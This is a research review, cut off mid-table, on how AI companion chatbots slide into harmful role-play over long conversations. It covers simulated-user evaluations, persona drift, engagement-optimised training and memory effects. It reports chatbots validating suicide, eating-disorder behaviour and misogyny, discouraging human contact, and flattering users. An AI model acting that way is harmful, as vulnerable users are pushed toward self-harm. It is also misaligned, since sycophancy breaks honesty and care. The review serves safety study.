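Researchers can't ethically encourage a depressed person to explore self-harm with a chatbot, so some use a second language model to play the user. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) created nine simulated users. Eight were made up of one man and one woman with each of four conditions: depression, an anxiety disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and an eating disorder. The ninth was an incel, a man from an online subculture that blames women for its members' lack of sex and relationships. A clinical psychologist reviewed the descriptions of the simulated users.

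Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the users' messages, and a separate checking step made it rewrite any that strayed from the character or the scenario. The real Replika app replied, through paid accounts set to boyfriend or girlfriend mode. Each simulated user first made small talk about family, work and hobbies, because Replika may treat a new account differently from an established one. The user then went through nine scenarios of up to 15 turns each, four written for its condition and five shared by all users. In total, there were 25 different scenarios and 1,674 pairs of messages. GPT-5 judged whether each reply was harmful, given what the user had just said.

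About 15% of Replika's replies were harmful by this measure, but the rate varied enormously between scenarios.

| Simulated user and scenario | Replies judged harmful |
|---|---|
| Eating disorder: making up for having eaten | 62.5% |
| Eating disorder: fear of other people's judgment | 62.5% |
| PTSD: substance use | 56.2% |
| All users: risky sexual role-play | 48.6% |
| Depression: withdrawing from other people | 46.9% |
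| Incel: violent fantasy | 31.2% |
| Incel: mobilizing others | 18.8% |
| Depression: thinking about suicide in passing | 6.2% |
| Depression: actively considering suicide | 0.0% |
| Anxiety: all four scenarios | 0.0% |

In the sexual role-play, the harm often lay in continuing a scene after it had turned violent. In the incel scenarios, Replika tended to agree with the user's resentment of women.

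The depression results are the most relevant to slow escalation. Replika responded well when the user openly considered suicide, but badly when the user was only pulling away from friends. In one of the withdrawal conversations, it told the user they didn't need anyone else. A user who gets worse gradually could keep pulling away for a long time before saying anything that sounds like an emergency.

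These percentages come from very few replies, though. They are consistent with about 16 replies per scenario for each simulated user, so the 31.2% for violent fantasy is probably five replies out of 16 in a single conversation. The figure for risky sexual role-play is more reliable because all nine simulated users took part, making it about 70 replies out of 144.

Another weakness is the use of GPT-5 as the judge. Juneja and Lomidze labeled 250 pairs by hand, and GPT-5 agreed with them on 86.8%. But if about 15% of those pairs were harmful, a judge that called every reply harmless would have agreed with them on about 85%, so the agreement figure doesn't show how well GPT-5 identifies the harmful ones.

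Replika's replies depended heavily on the user's previous message. They were harmful 65.8% of the time when the user stated an intention to do something risky, compared with 21.4% after a disclosure of risk, such as admitting to a dangerous habit, and 13.6% after a harmful belief. Replika supported or mirrored the user in 90.9% of all its replies and set a boundary in only 1.4%. Mirroring that is harmless in a conversation about gardening becomes dangerous when the user plans to stop eating.

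The risk per turn can therefore rise during a conversation without any drift in the model's behavior. If the user's messages get darker and the model keeps agreeing as it did at the start, its replies get more harmful. In a role-play, though, the persona's last suggestion may have prompted the user's darker message.

Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.AI with the same users and scenarios. Overall, 35.7% of replies were harmful, rising to 60.3% after a user stated an intention to do something risky. They don't break down the harm in either app by turn, so their results can't show whether the fifteenth reply was more harmful than the first. The scenarios also introduced the dangerous subject on purpose, so the rates measure how often the apps respond harmfully to such subjects, not how often those subjects come up.

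### A crisis at two levels of severity

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), a team led from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, ran a larger test in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. They wrote six simulated users in suicidal distress, including two teenagers and an elderly widow. Each had an ideation version, with thoughts of suicide but no plan, and a more severe planning version, with a method or a time in mind.

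Gemma 3, an open model from Google, played the users in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The companions were Replika and three Character.AI personas (Best Friend, Therapist and Bully Cheerleader). The general assistants were Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.4 flagged nine kinds of harmful behavior in the transcripts, such as validating a harmful belief, discouraging human contact or moving the user closer to acting. A single reply can earn several flags, so a conversation with 18 flags may have fewer than 18 harmful replies.

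The companions averaged 15.1 red flags per conversation and the general assistants averaged 5.0, though the assistants varied widely. Grok averaged 12.0, the same as Replika, while Claude averaged 1.4. The two stages also affected the systems differently.

| Average red flags per conversation | Ideation | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Character.AI, Best Friend | 10.6 | 21.2 |
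| Character.AI, Therapist | 12.2 | 17.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 8.9 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini became more careful when the user had a plan. Gemini's share of conversations with five or more flags fell from 43% to 28%. The companions became less careful. They shamed the user less often at the planning stage, but they more often glorified suicide, encouraged the next step and gave information about methods. The Character.AI personas also responded with appropriate seriousness less often. Depending on the persona, they fully recognized the risk in 62% to 88% of conversations at ideation, but in only 17% to 28% at planning.

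Ideation and planning were separate conversations, and each simulated user began at its assigned stage. The comparison therefore shows how a system behaves at two levels of severity, but does not measure escalation within a conversation. It does suggest that if a role-play drifted from ideation to planning, GPT-5.5 would probably become safer as the danger became explicit, and Replika would not.

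That result is hard to reconcile with the zero that Juneja and Lomidze recorded for Replika when a depressed user actively considered suicide. The two tests used different simulated users, scoring rules and judges, and the app may have changed between them. Liao and colleagues warn that some of the gap between stages may come from changes in how the simulated user engages, or from the judge, which could be quicker to flag a reply when the surrounding talk is more explicit. Six expert reviewers approved the definitions of the flags but did not rate the labels that the judge, GPT-5.4, gave to actual transcripts. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, one of the safest systems in the test. The difference between 1.3 and 18.0 is too large to be explained by a slight bias in the judge, but smaller differences in the ranking are less reliable.

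### Length without dark content

Testing whether conversation length itself weakens a model's safety requires asking the same question early and late in a conversation. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) did this with seven models and eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. The models ranged from small open ones with 4 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

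The researchers first had each model play each character for more than 100 rounds. In one kind of dialogue, an interviewer asked about the character's life and tastes. In the other, the user wanted ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for a trip to Lyon. The researchers then cut every dialogue at ten points, from before the first round to the end, and added a test question at each cut. The safety questions came from XSTest, which pairs unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar, such as a question about killing a neighbor and one about killing (stopping) a Python script. Since the questions were identical at every cut, any change in the answers had to come from the preceding dialogue.

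At the start, a model playing a character was more likely to answer an unsafe question than the same model without a character. As the dialogue grew, it refused more of these questions, and its refusal rate moved toward that of the model without a character. With no prior dialogue, Gemma 3 as Lestat eagerly and theatrically answered a question about hurting someone, but after 102 rounds it refused flatly. But as the interviews went on, the models also began refusing more of the harmless questions. At the start, one model helped to stage a massacre for a TV show, and at the end it declined to do so.

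The models became safer because they played their characters less faithfully as the dialogue went on. Scores for the character's knowledge, style and consistency all fell, faster in the recipe-and-travel version than in the interviews. The characters' wording also became much less distinct from the plain model's. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing text outweighs the short character description, so the model returns to its default behavior. Larger models kept their characters better but still lost some of them. Another model assigned the scores, and it agreed reasonably well with one researcher's ratings of 250 answers (a kappa of 0.65).

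Of the studies here, this one is the clearest test for drift, and its result was the opposite of gradual escalation. On this evidence, a model's refusals do not weaken over 100 rounds of conversation.

The dialogues with characters such as HAL and Lestat were benign, however, so the study tests length without escalating content. The unsafe questions were also unrelated to the hundred rounds before them, which covered topics such as favorite books or shortbread. In a gradual escalation, each request follows from the scene before it and is usually only a little worse. By turn 100, a companion role-play would also contain many of the character's own words and actions, which might help the model stay in character where a string of recipes did not. (Models can also move away from their default character, which is the subject of research on the Assistant Axis.) The study supports only the narrow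 conclusion that if a long role-play does become more dangerous, the number of turns is probably not enough to explain it.

### Extremist conversations, scored turn by turn

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization that studies extremism, tested conversations in which the content does matter. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) reports on 180 conversations with ten chatbots about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. An analyst posed as a user who was curious about extremist ideas, already believed them, or wanted to act on them, but none of the conversations were role-play in the sense of a shared story. Three of the chatbots were companions (Character.AI, Replika and Nomi), which the analysts set up as friends.

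Each conversation opened with two fixed prompts, and the analyst then asked their own questions, up to a total of ten. Two analysts scored every reply for risk from 1 to 5. A 2 means mild engagement without endorsement, a 3 means partly accepting a harmful view, and a 5 means endorsing or helping with harm. Arya, a chatbot from the fringe platform Gab, scored 4 or 5 on 162 of its 180 replies, which is why much of the analysis treats it separately.

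For the other nine, the average risk rose from 1.6 at the beginning of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. This is a score per reply, so more turns alone can't explain the rise. Selection can't explain much of it either, since nearly all the conversations ran to the full ten prompts. But the analysts had instructions to press harder wherever a chatbot validated a harmful idea or contradicted itself, so the later prompts may have been better at exposing weaknesses. The rise is also small, and an average of 2.1 still counts as low risk on the scale.

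Darker subject matter doesn't seem to explain the increase within conversations, since scores stayed about the same whether the supposed user was merely curious or wanted to act. Dukić and colleagues see this as a failing because the safeguards should have become stronger as the danger grew. The similar scores also mean that the increase probably has something to do with the exchange itself, either the analysts' pressing or the chatbots' own earlier replies.

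The chatbots tended to keep whatever stance they had taken, and one that started by validating the user seldom became firmer later. If companion role-plays work the same way, the risk could depend heavily on how a persona responds to the first slightly dark remark, and it would vary more between conversations than between early and late turns of the same one.

The companions were more likely than most general assistants to agree uncritically from the start. Uncritical agreement was the main response in 48.9% of Nomi's replies, 42.5% of Replika's and 20.6% of Character.AI's, against 3% to 7% for ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. Gemini and Meta's assistant were closer to Character.AI, at 23.9% and 19.4%. The comparison is a little unfair to the companions, because the analysts had given them traits likely to encourage agreement, such as "edgy" and "judgement-free".

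Grok did well here, responding mainly with active pushback and resources in about three-quarters of its replies, but it was among the worst systems in the suicide test. The two tests involved different versions (Grok 4 and Grok 4.3) and different subjects, so a chatbot's record on one kind of harm may not predict its record on another very well. Claude was the only system that consistently de-escalated as the conversation went on.

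## Why do the model and the user accept the next step?

Once the model has written that Tomas locked the door, that event is part of the context for every later reply. The model then predicts how a story continues after a man has hidden the oars and locked the door. An apology and a bowl of soup are still possible, but they are less likely than they were at turn 10.

### The model reads its own replies

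At the start of a role-play, nearly everything the model has to go on is the persona description, but the description soon becomes a small part of the context. If it runs to 300 words and each turn adds 150, it makes up less than 2% of the context by turn 110, and much of the rest is Tomas talking. If the description calls him gentle and his last twenty replies show him guarding a door, the model now has more evidence about who he is from the replies than from the description.

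Some researchers think that long conversations weaken instructions in this way. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites experiments by Li and colleagues, who found that models strayed from their assigned role within as few as eight rounds. They suggest the cause is attention decay, in which the instructions at the top lose influence as the text below them grows. In other work cited there, models that stopped following a user's instructions went back to their default behavior. In *Persistent Personas?*, a model playing the vampire Lestat also went back to being a polite assistant after a hundred rounds of tests. But a companion role-play is full of the character's own lines, so a model that stops following the character description might continue playing Tomas as he was in the last twenty turns instead of returning to the default assistant. This is an inference from the mechanism, and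 those experiments didn't test it.

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's last reply affects its next one. They asked three open models series of related questions in 20-turn conversations, and compared how often a model refused right after a refusal with how often it refused right after an answer. The two rates would be equal if the previous reply made no difference. On one set of unsafe requests, the models refused about 90% of the time after a refusal and about 33% of the time after an answer.

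Most of that gap probably comes from the order of the questions. Simhi and colleagues had sorted them by similarity, so a run of refusals may be a run of questions that the model would have refused anyway. They checked this with one of the models, Llama 3.1, by holding the question fixed and varying only what the model had done just before. The gap calculated from their figures was then about 17 points on the same set of requests and 5 on another. For sycophancy, which they tested with questions where the user suggests an answer, the gap was 13 to 20 points. A model is therefore somewhat more likely to go along with the user on a given question if it has just done so on another.

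The last reply had the most influence, but replies two and three turns back still had some. The influence of earlier replies also faded when the questions jumped between unrelated topics. Role-play rarely jumps like that, since it can keep the same two characters and setting for weeks.

Carryover also applies to refusals, so one refusal makes the next more likely. If Tomas laughs and gives the oars back, that goes into the context too. Carryover may partly explain why the chatbots in the extremism tests by Dukić and colleagues tended to keep whatever stance they started with.

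Some behavior hardly depends on the conversation's history. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) reports interviews in which chatbots were asked about themselves, in some sessions as if they were therapy clients, and counts recurring themes in their answers. In half of the comparison the chatbots could see their earlier answers, and in the other half they answered each question without that history. Across all the models, removing the history made little difference (an effect size of 0.13, with a confidence interval that includes zero), although the effect was large for ChatGPT (0.97). In general, then, the conversation strengthened a pattern already available at the first question. Crystal, the Nomi companion that needed only six prompts, seems to be a similar case.

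### Drift away from the default character

Training gives a chat model a default character, usually a helpful and fairly cautious assistant. In this report, persona drift means movement away from that default. (Some papers, including *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, use the term for a model that slips out of an assigned role, which is almost the opposite.) The main evidence comes from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026), which presents a way to measure this movement away from the default inside the model.

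As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Similar content tends to produce similar activations, so researchers can treat them as positions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lu and colleagues looked for the direction in that space that separates the default assistant from everyone else. They did it in five steps, separately for three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B):

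1. With help from another model, they drew up 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and oracle. They wrote five instructions for each role and 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how one views people who take credit for others' work.
2. The model answered every question under every instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A second model judged whether each answer really played the role, so that they could set aside those that didn't.
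3. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers, which gave each role a single position.
4. They had the model answer the same questions as itself and averaged those activations too.
5. They subtracted the average position of the roles from the position of the default assistant. The result, *v*, is the Assistant Axis.

A new reply's position on the axis is the projection *h* · *v*, where *h* is the average of the reply's activations. The higher the value, the more the model is working as it does when it answers as itself rather than when it plays a character.

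Two checks suggest that this direction is not just an accident of the chosen roles. Lu and colleagues used a standard statistical method to find the main way the roles differ, without labelling which one is the assistant. It produced nearly the same ordering in all three models. In Llama, for example, the ghost, the hermit and the bard were at one end and the tutor, the reviewer and the consultant at the other. They also changed the activations directly. Pushing a model toward the assistant end made it less likely to comply when instructed to play a harmful character. Models pushed the other way were more likely to take on a new identity, and Qwen would invent a birthplace and years of work experience.

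They then measured how far the models' replies moved from the default during conversations, with three other models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2) playing the user. There were 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each of four subjects. In conversations about coding or writing, the replies stayed near the default. When the simulated user worked through emotional problems, or pressed the model about its own nature and awareness, the replies moved well away from it. This happened in all three models tested and with all three simulated users, although none of the simulated users was attempting a jailbreak.

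The model was reliably low on the axis after certain messages. In many of them, the user disclosed something painful, asked the model to describe its inner experience, or told it to stop hedging. Requests to write in a particular voice had the same effect, and a companion role-play is one long request of that kind. Technical questions and requests for checklists or edits kept the model close to its default.

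Lu and colleagues also tested how well the latest user message predicts the position of the reply. They converted about 15,000 messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and fitted a regression. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

The second figure, though it sounds like a contradiction, is roughly what one would expect if the model's position at each turn depended only on the latest message. The change from the last reply would then depend on both the latest message and the one before it, but the regression included only the latest. Consecutive messages in a conversation about one thing are also usually similar, so the expected change would be close to zero and most of what remained would be noise.

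The drift seems to come more from the conversation than from any momentum inside the model. A model at turn 14 of a painful conversation is responding to a painful message, and it would probably respond similarly if that message came first. One of the paper's examples supports this. An opening instruction had made Qwen play a dealer in illegal financial information, a role far from its default. The user then asked for ordinary explanations of how investing works, and after enough of these the model was back in its usual range. It refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns, after complying consistently with earlier ones.

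The regression may attribute some of the model's influence to the user, because user messages aren't independent of what came before. A message at turn 14, for example, reflects thirteen earlier replies from the model.

Distance from the default matters because it is moderately correlated with harmful answers. Lu and colleagues tested this with two-turn exchanges. The model took on one of the 275 roles and answered a harmless question, then received one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Squaring the correlation shows that distance accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Much of the rest depends on the character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Harmful answers very rarely followed replies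 at the assistant end, so distance seems to make them possible but not certain.

A longer example looks much more like gradual escalation. A simulated user in emotional distress grew attached to Llama over many turns. The model was careful at first and said it was there to help. Later it told the user that it had never met anyone like them, and its position on the axis slowly fell during the conversation. The user then said they no longer wanted to talk to anybody else, and finally that they wanted to leave the world behind. Llama endorsed this as an escape from pain and didn't recognize the emergency. When a method called activation capping held its activations near the default, the same model answered the same messages by pointing to the user's distress and to other people.

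Lu and colleagues set up conversations like this one to look for concerning behavior, and they chose this case because it went wrong. It shows that escalation can happen without a jailbreak, but not how often it does.

None of these tests used a companion product. The 15-turn conversations began with no instructions, so the model started out as the assistant, whereas Tomas is in persona from the start. A companion persona probably puts the model some distance from its default before the user types anything, and Lu and colleagues didn't measure how 150 turns affect a model that begins there. Their three models were also fairly small and either had no reasoning training or had reasoning switched off.

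The reassuring result about coding may hold only for short conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) found persona drift across 23 models from ten organizations in coding sessions where a model takes thousands of small steps by itself (9,643 in the main example). Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly moved. Fifteen turns may be too few to show this. The two studies measured drift differently, but the finding is still a reason not to treat emotional talk as the only cause.

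### Training that rewards agreement

A model that stays close to its default may still agree too readily, so drift can't be the whole explanation. Juneja and Lomidze use the term "unqualified emotional alignment" for Replika's tendency to support nearly everything the user says. General assistants do this too. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* cites research in which language models affirmed users about 50% more often than people did.

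Preference training is a likely source of the model's tendency to agree, because raters tend to like being agreed with. Their preference doesn't have to be strong. For example, if an agreeable reply scores 0.4 higher than one that objects, raters would pick it about 60% of the time, by the formula for rater choices, 1 / (1 + e^−0.4).

Training can turn this mild taste into a firm habit. In the standard version, a setting called β controls how closely the model must stay to its earlier self. A model that fully optimizes the objective multiplies the odds of one reply over another by

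e^((r_A − r_B) / β).

If the lead is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the factor is e^4, so two replies that were equally likely before training would be about 55 to 1 in favor of agreement after it. Real training stops well short of the optimum, and developers can reward honest disagreement, but a model can still end up agreeing far more consistently than any of its raters would have asked for.

In a role-play, agreeing with the user can plausibly be justified as staying in character. If the user writes that nobody is going to look for her, a reply that accepts this is sycophantic, but it is also good fiction and a faithful portrayal of Tomas. A rater who sees only that exchange could reasonably mark it as the better reply.

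Companion companies can also train their models on what users do instead of on raters' opinions. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system at Chai in unusual detail. The researchers began with a 6-billion-parameter model that they had trained further on novels, because ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then trained a smaller model to predict from a reply and the text before it whether the user would keep chatting. This model learned from up to 24 million examples out of a collection of 50 million, and no one had to rate them, because a reply counted as engaging if the user went on to send more messages.

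For every turn, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the user saw only the one with the highest predicted engagement. In a live test, conversations with a version trained on 12 million examples were on average 51% longer than those with the same chatbot without this selection step. In a separate 30-day test, the share of users still using the chatbot at the end was 30% higher for the best variant than for the comparison group.

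Irvine and colleagues didn't measure harm, so it's unclear whether the selected replies were any darker, but they could have been. Suppose one candidate in ten raises the severity of the story, and such replies always get the highest score because they make people want to know what happens next. The chance that at least one of four candidates does so is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%, so the user would see an escalation on about a third of turns instead of a tenth. In most of the tests, the scoring model also read only the last 256 tokens, a couple of hundred words. At turn 80 of the lighthouse story, that text would include a quarrel about the oars but not the soup.

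But engagement depends on more than drama. Chai's users could ask for a different reply when they disliked one, and the researchers also trained on that signal. Predicting whether a user would reject a reply improved 30-day retention by 25%, compared with 12% for predicting whether the conversation would continue. The best-performing variant combined the two. A system trained on rejections should learn to avoid advances that most users don't want, but it would do little for a user who accepts each small step and regrets the overall result.

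This evidence comes from one company in 2023, and its model was tiny by current standards. Providers often say they don't optimize for time spent, as Moore and colleagues point out, and outsiders can rarely check. The chat logs from harmed users can't establish whether training for engagement causes the escalation either. Most of those chats were with GPT-4o, a general assistant. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Training for either agreement or engagement would produce this pattern. Even without such training, a model trained on many romance novels could predict what tends to follow "I think I love you".

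### What memory brings back the next day

Closing the app could interrupt the escalation, because a new session starts with a short context, without the 150 turns that led to the lighthouse gallery. But a companion with stored memories brings some of the old story into the new session, and recent tests suggest that a short note can influence a model more than the full conversation it came from.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, built a test for this at Writer, an AI company. They took questions with known answers in science, medicine and everyday morality, and wrote short conversations in which a user states a belief that points to the wrong answer. In the moral cases, the user holds some principle that would excuse bad behavior. The model then had to answer the question itself. It did so with no history, with the whole earlier conversation, or with the notes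 that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted. Bensal and colleagues counted how often a model that was right without history switched to the user's wrong answer. For GPT-5.2, the results were:

| What the model could see | Switched, moral questions | Switched, science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| The whole earlier conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
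| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

The small rate in the first row comes from random variation between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0, and the worst model, Kimi K2.5, reached 69.8%. The Mem0 notes for a moral question averaged only 47 tokens, about two sentences.

Bensal and colleagues mainly blame memory systems' tendency to save what the user believes and drop the reply that argued against it. With Mem0, it made almost no difference whether the assistant in the old conversation had supported the user's mistake or criticized it (43.7% against 42.1%). The difference was larger with Zep, which seems to keep more of the assistant's side. If the user had accepted the criticism, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9%. Memory can also reinforce correct beliefs. When the user had been right, stored memories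 corrected the model's answers to 72% to 87% of the moral questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

This suggests that notes on an escalating role-play may keep the step the user accepted and lose her objections to it. Suppose the woman in the lighthouse story objected to the locked door for ten turns before she gave in. The full log includes her objection, but a note might record only that Tomas locks the door at night to keep her safe. With only that note next week, the model would lack the quarrel that should have made it hesitate. If she had made Tomas promise never to do it again, a note might have recorded that too.

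Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, found even higher failure rates. They gave 18 models a list of stored memories together with a question that called for a neutral answer, and the median model failed on 97% of the items by deferring to the user's beliefs or identity. The rate is so high partly because they used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then kept the ones that also worked on other models. The result shows that nearly every model has this weakness, but it doesn't measure how often memory spoils ordinary answers.

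The other test may be closer to the companion case. It measured how often models bring memories from one part of a user's life into an unrelated one, such as using details of a private relationship to answer a medical question. The median failure rate was 53%, again on items selected to be hard. A companion's notes can mix events from the story with facts about the user. If a user asks for advice about a real argument with her sister, the model shouldn't draw on a note from the story saying that nobody will come looking for her.

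Both tests were about beliefs and facts, and neither used a companion app or a relationship that had grown darker over weeks. A summary might also sometimes help by dropping the most extreme lines, but the coding sessions in *ContextEcho* offer some evidence against relying on that. Software in those sessions regularly replaced old text with a shorter version, and this didn't reliably return the model to its default character.

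### Why a person goes along

The user could object at any of these points, and many did in the Replika reviews. Some older findings from psychology may help explain why others don't, though nearly all come from experiments without a chatbot.

The best-known explanation is the foot-in-the-door effect. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser's *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966) describes experiments with residents of Palo Alto, California. A caller asked housewives a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later he called again and asked them to let five or six men into the house for two hours to go through the cupboards and list the products. Of the 36 women who had answered the first questions, 19 (53%) agreed, compared with 8 of the 36 (22%) who heard only the large request.

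In a second experiment, the large request was to put a big, ugly sign about careful driving on the front lawn. Only 17% of people agreed when they had received no earlier request, compared with 76% of those who had earlier accepted a small sign about safe driving. Agreement was 47% even among people who had done an unrelated favor for a different person, signing a petition to keep California beautiful. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who do a small favor come to see themselves as the sort of person who helps.

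Later studies found a much smaller effect on average, and many found none. The comparison with role-play is also loose. The housewives faced one large jump after one small favor, and saying no meant disappointing a live caller. A companion user can reject a line by asking for another, without disappointing anyone. The change in self-image might still carry over. A woman who has played the quarrel about the oars as flirtation has, to some extent, decided what sort of story this is and what sort of character she plays.

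Characters in role-play often act without asking for agreement. Tomas hides the oars without asking, and she has to notice and decide whether she minds. *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009), by Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman, describes four laboratory experiments in which participants approved or rejected other people's estimates of the money in jars of coins. In one condition the estimates became dishonest in a single jump, and in the other they crept up to the same point over many rounds. Participants approved more dishonest estimates when the change was gradual. Gino and Bazerman attribute at least part of this to participants failing to notice the dishonesty, rather than choosing to ignore it.

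The finding fits gradual escalation well, since a user who compares each reply with the last one will rarely see a large difference. There are two reasons to be cautious about it, though. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found research misconduct in four papers, which she disputes. The 2009 experiments aren't in those papers. The setting also differs, because an auditor has a duty to object, whereas a reader of fiction expects the story to change.

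Reciprocal self-disclosure leads to escalation by making the two sides feel closer, even if both notice each step. When one person reveals something private, the other tends to answer with something equally private, and both feel closer. In *The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness* (1997), Arthur Aron and colleagues had pairs of strangers spend 45 minutes on questions that became steadily more personal, while other pairs made small talk. Afterward, the first group rated their closeness at about 4.1 on a seven-point scale, against 3.3 for the second. Tomas reciprocates in the same way at turn 20, when he answers her dread of going home with his own loneliness. A model can always match a user's confession because it can invent one.

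Of the three effects, this one has a reasonably close test on a chatbot. In *"I Hear You, I Feel You"* (2020), Lee, Yamashita and Huang had 47 people chat with one for three weeks. The chatbot revealed nothing about itself to some people, a little to others, and a lot to the rest. Those who heard the most personal revelations gave deeper answers to sensitive questions. The chatbot followed a script, and the researchers wanted people to open up about their mental health, so the deeper answers were a success rather than a harm. More personal disclosure also isn't the same as more severe content. Disclosure can lead a user to talk about suicidal thoughts, which may be exactly what she needs, but the model may handle the subject badly.

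Nobody seems to have repeated Freedman and Fraser's design or Gino and Bazerman's with a companion persona. Either would be fairly easy to adapt with harmless content. For example, one group of users could talk to a persona that becomes bossy in a single reply, and another group to a persona that becomes equally bossy over fifty replies. Researchers could then count how many users in each group object.

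A user may also accept the next step because she likes it, or at least because she is curious about it and can have it immediately. Many users would give this explanation rather than the ones above, which all treat the user as carried along by the process. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang et al., 2026) analyzed 334 Reddit posts and comments about compulsive chatbot use and found that escapist role-play was one of three patterns. It attributes people's attachment to the chatbot to getting exactly what they wanted for almost no effort. Sexual content came up in several cases.

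Standard accounts of addiction include tolerance, the need for more of something to get the same effect. Tolerance is another reason for the steps to get bigger, since a scene that was exciting last week may be dull now. In companion chat, though, it could just as well lead to longer sessions as to darker ones. The posts on addiction forums also come from people who already thought they had a problem, and most users who enjoy a dramatic story presumably never write there.

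Users also lose something by leaving, and companies can make that loss feel larger. Shen and colleagues quote the message that Character.AI showed in 2025 to people about to delete their accounts, which listed "the love that we shared" among the things they would lose. A user with months of chat history may accept a turn in the story that would have made her close the app on the first evening.

### Two sides that answer each other

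A conversation can also end up far from where it started without either side trying to take it there. The clearest examples come from models talking to each other. Anthropic reported in 2025 that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, over 90% of the conversations went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and ended in a nearly wordless exchange of symbols, which became known as the "spiritual bliss" state. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) relay one possible explanation, which is that each copy replies a little more warmly than the other just did, and the small increases add up. They note that the phenomenon is still poorly understood.

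Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final messages settled into a recognizable style of its own, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, each shifted the other toward its own usual ending, but not equally. Claude Haiku changed its partners more than they changed it, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. No humans took part, and the debates covered topics like social policy. If the result applies to companions at all, it suggests that a persona's usual ending will matter most with users who mostly follow along.

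Very small increases are enough to cause this escalation. Suppose each reply is 0.05 points more severe than the user's message on the 10-point scale for the lighthouse story, far too little for anyone to notice, and the user then matches it. After 150 turns the story is at 7.5, about where the lighthouse gallery was, even though neither side remembers anything or has any momentum.

If the user holds back slightly, writing each message at 90% of the severity of the last reply, the story never gets above 0.5, because at that level her reduction cancels the model's increase. At 99%, it would still climb to about 3.9 by turn 150 and level off at 5. The arithmetic is the same if the model holds back instead. Real stories move in jumps, and no one has measured these rates in companion chats, but a slight, steady tendency to hold back on either side could make more difference than a firm refusal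 at turn 140.

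## Why do safety training and filters built around single messages miss it?

Much of the work on chatbot safety has gone into training models to give that firm refusal, and into filters that block a message when the model doesn't refuse. Gradual escalation seems to get past both. Four explanations are common, and some have much better support than others.

### Short training examples

If safety training mostly uses short examples, a long role-play is unlike most of what the model learned to refuse. At about 150 words a turn, the lighthouse story passes 22,000 words by turn 150, while a training example with one request and one reply might have 200. Training on such short examples may not carry over to a conversation that long.

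Short examples save developers time in preference training, where someone has to judge each reply. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need an hour and a half to reach turn 150 of a conversation, and could compare dozens of short exchanges in that time. But developers rarely publish the length of their safety-training examples, so the evidence that they keep them short for this reason is indirect.

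The best-known evidence is OpenAI's acknowledgment, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly points a user who mentions suicidal intent to a hotline, but many messages later gives an answer that breaks the rules. OpenAI published this in August 2025, the same month it was sued by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

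OpenAI is being sued, so it has little reason to invent a weakness like this. But it gave no figures, didn't say how long a "long" conversation is, and didn't explain why the weakness occurs. *Persistent Personas?* found that models grew more cautious over time, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement, but the conversations it studied were harmless, whereas the earlier messages in OpenAI's example include talk of suicide.

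Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures for the gap. It tested how often its models responded appropriately to single messages that clearly involved a risk of suicide or self-harm, and to whole conversations on the subject. In a third test, the model had to continue, from the middle, real conversations that users had shared as feedback. Older Claude models had handled some of these badly. The new model reads the old replies as its own, which makes it harder to change direction.

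| Appropriate responses | Single messages | Whole conversations | Continuing an old conversation |
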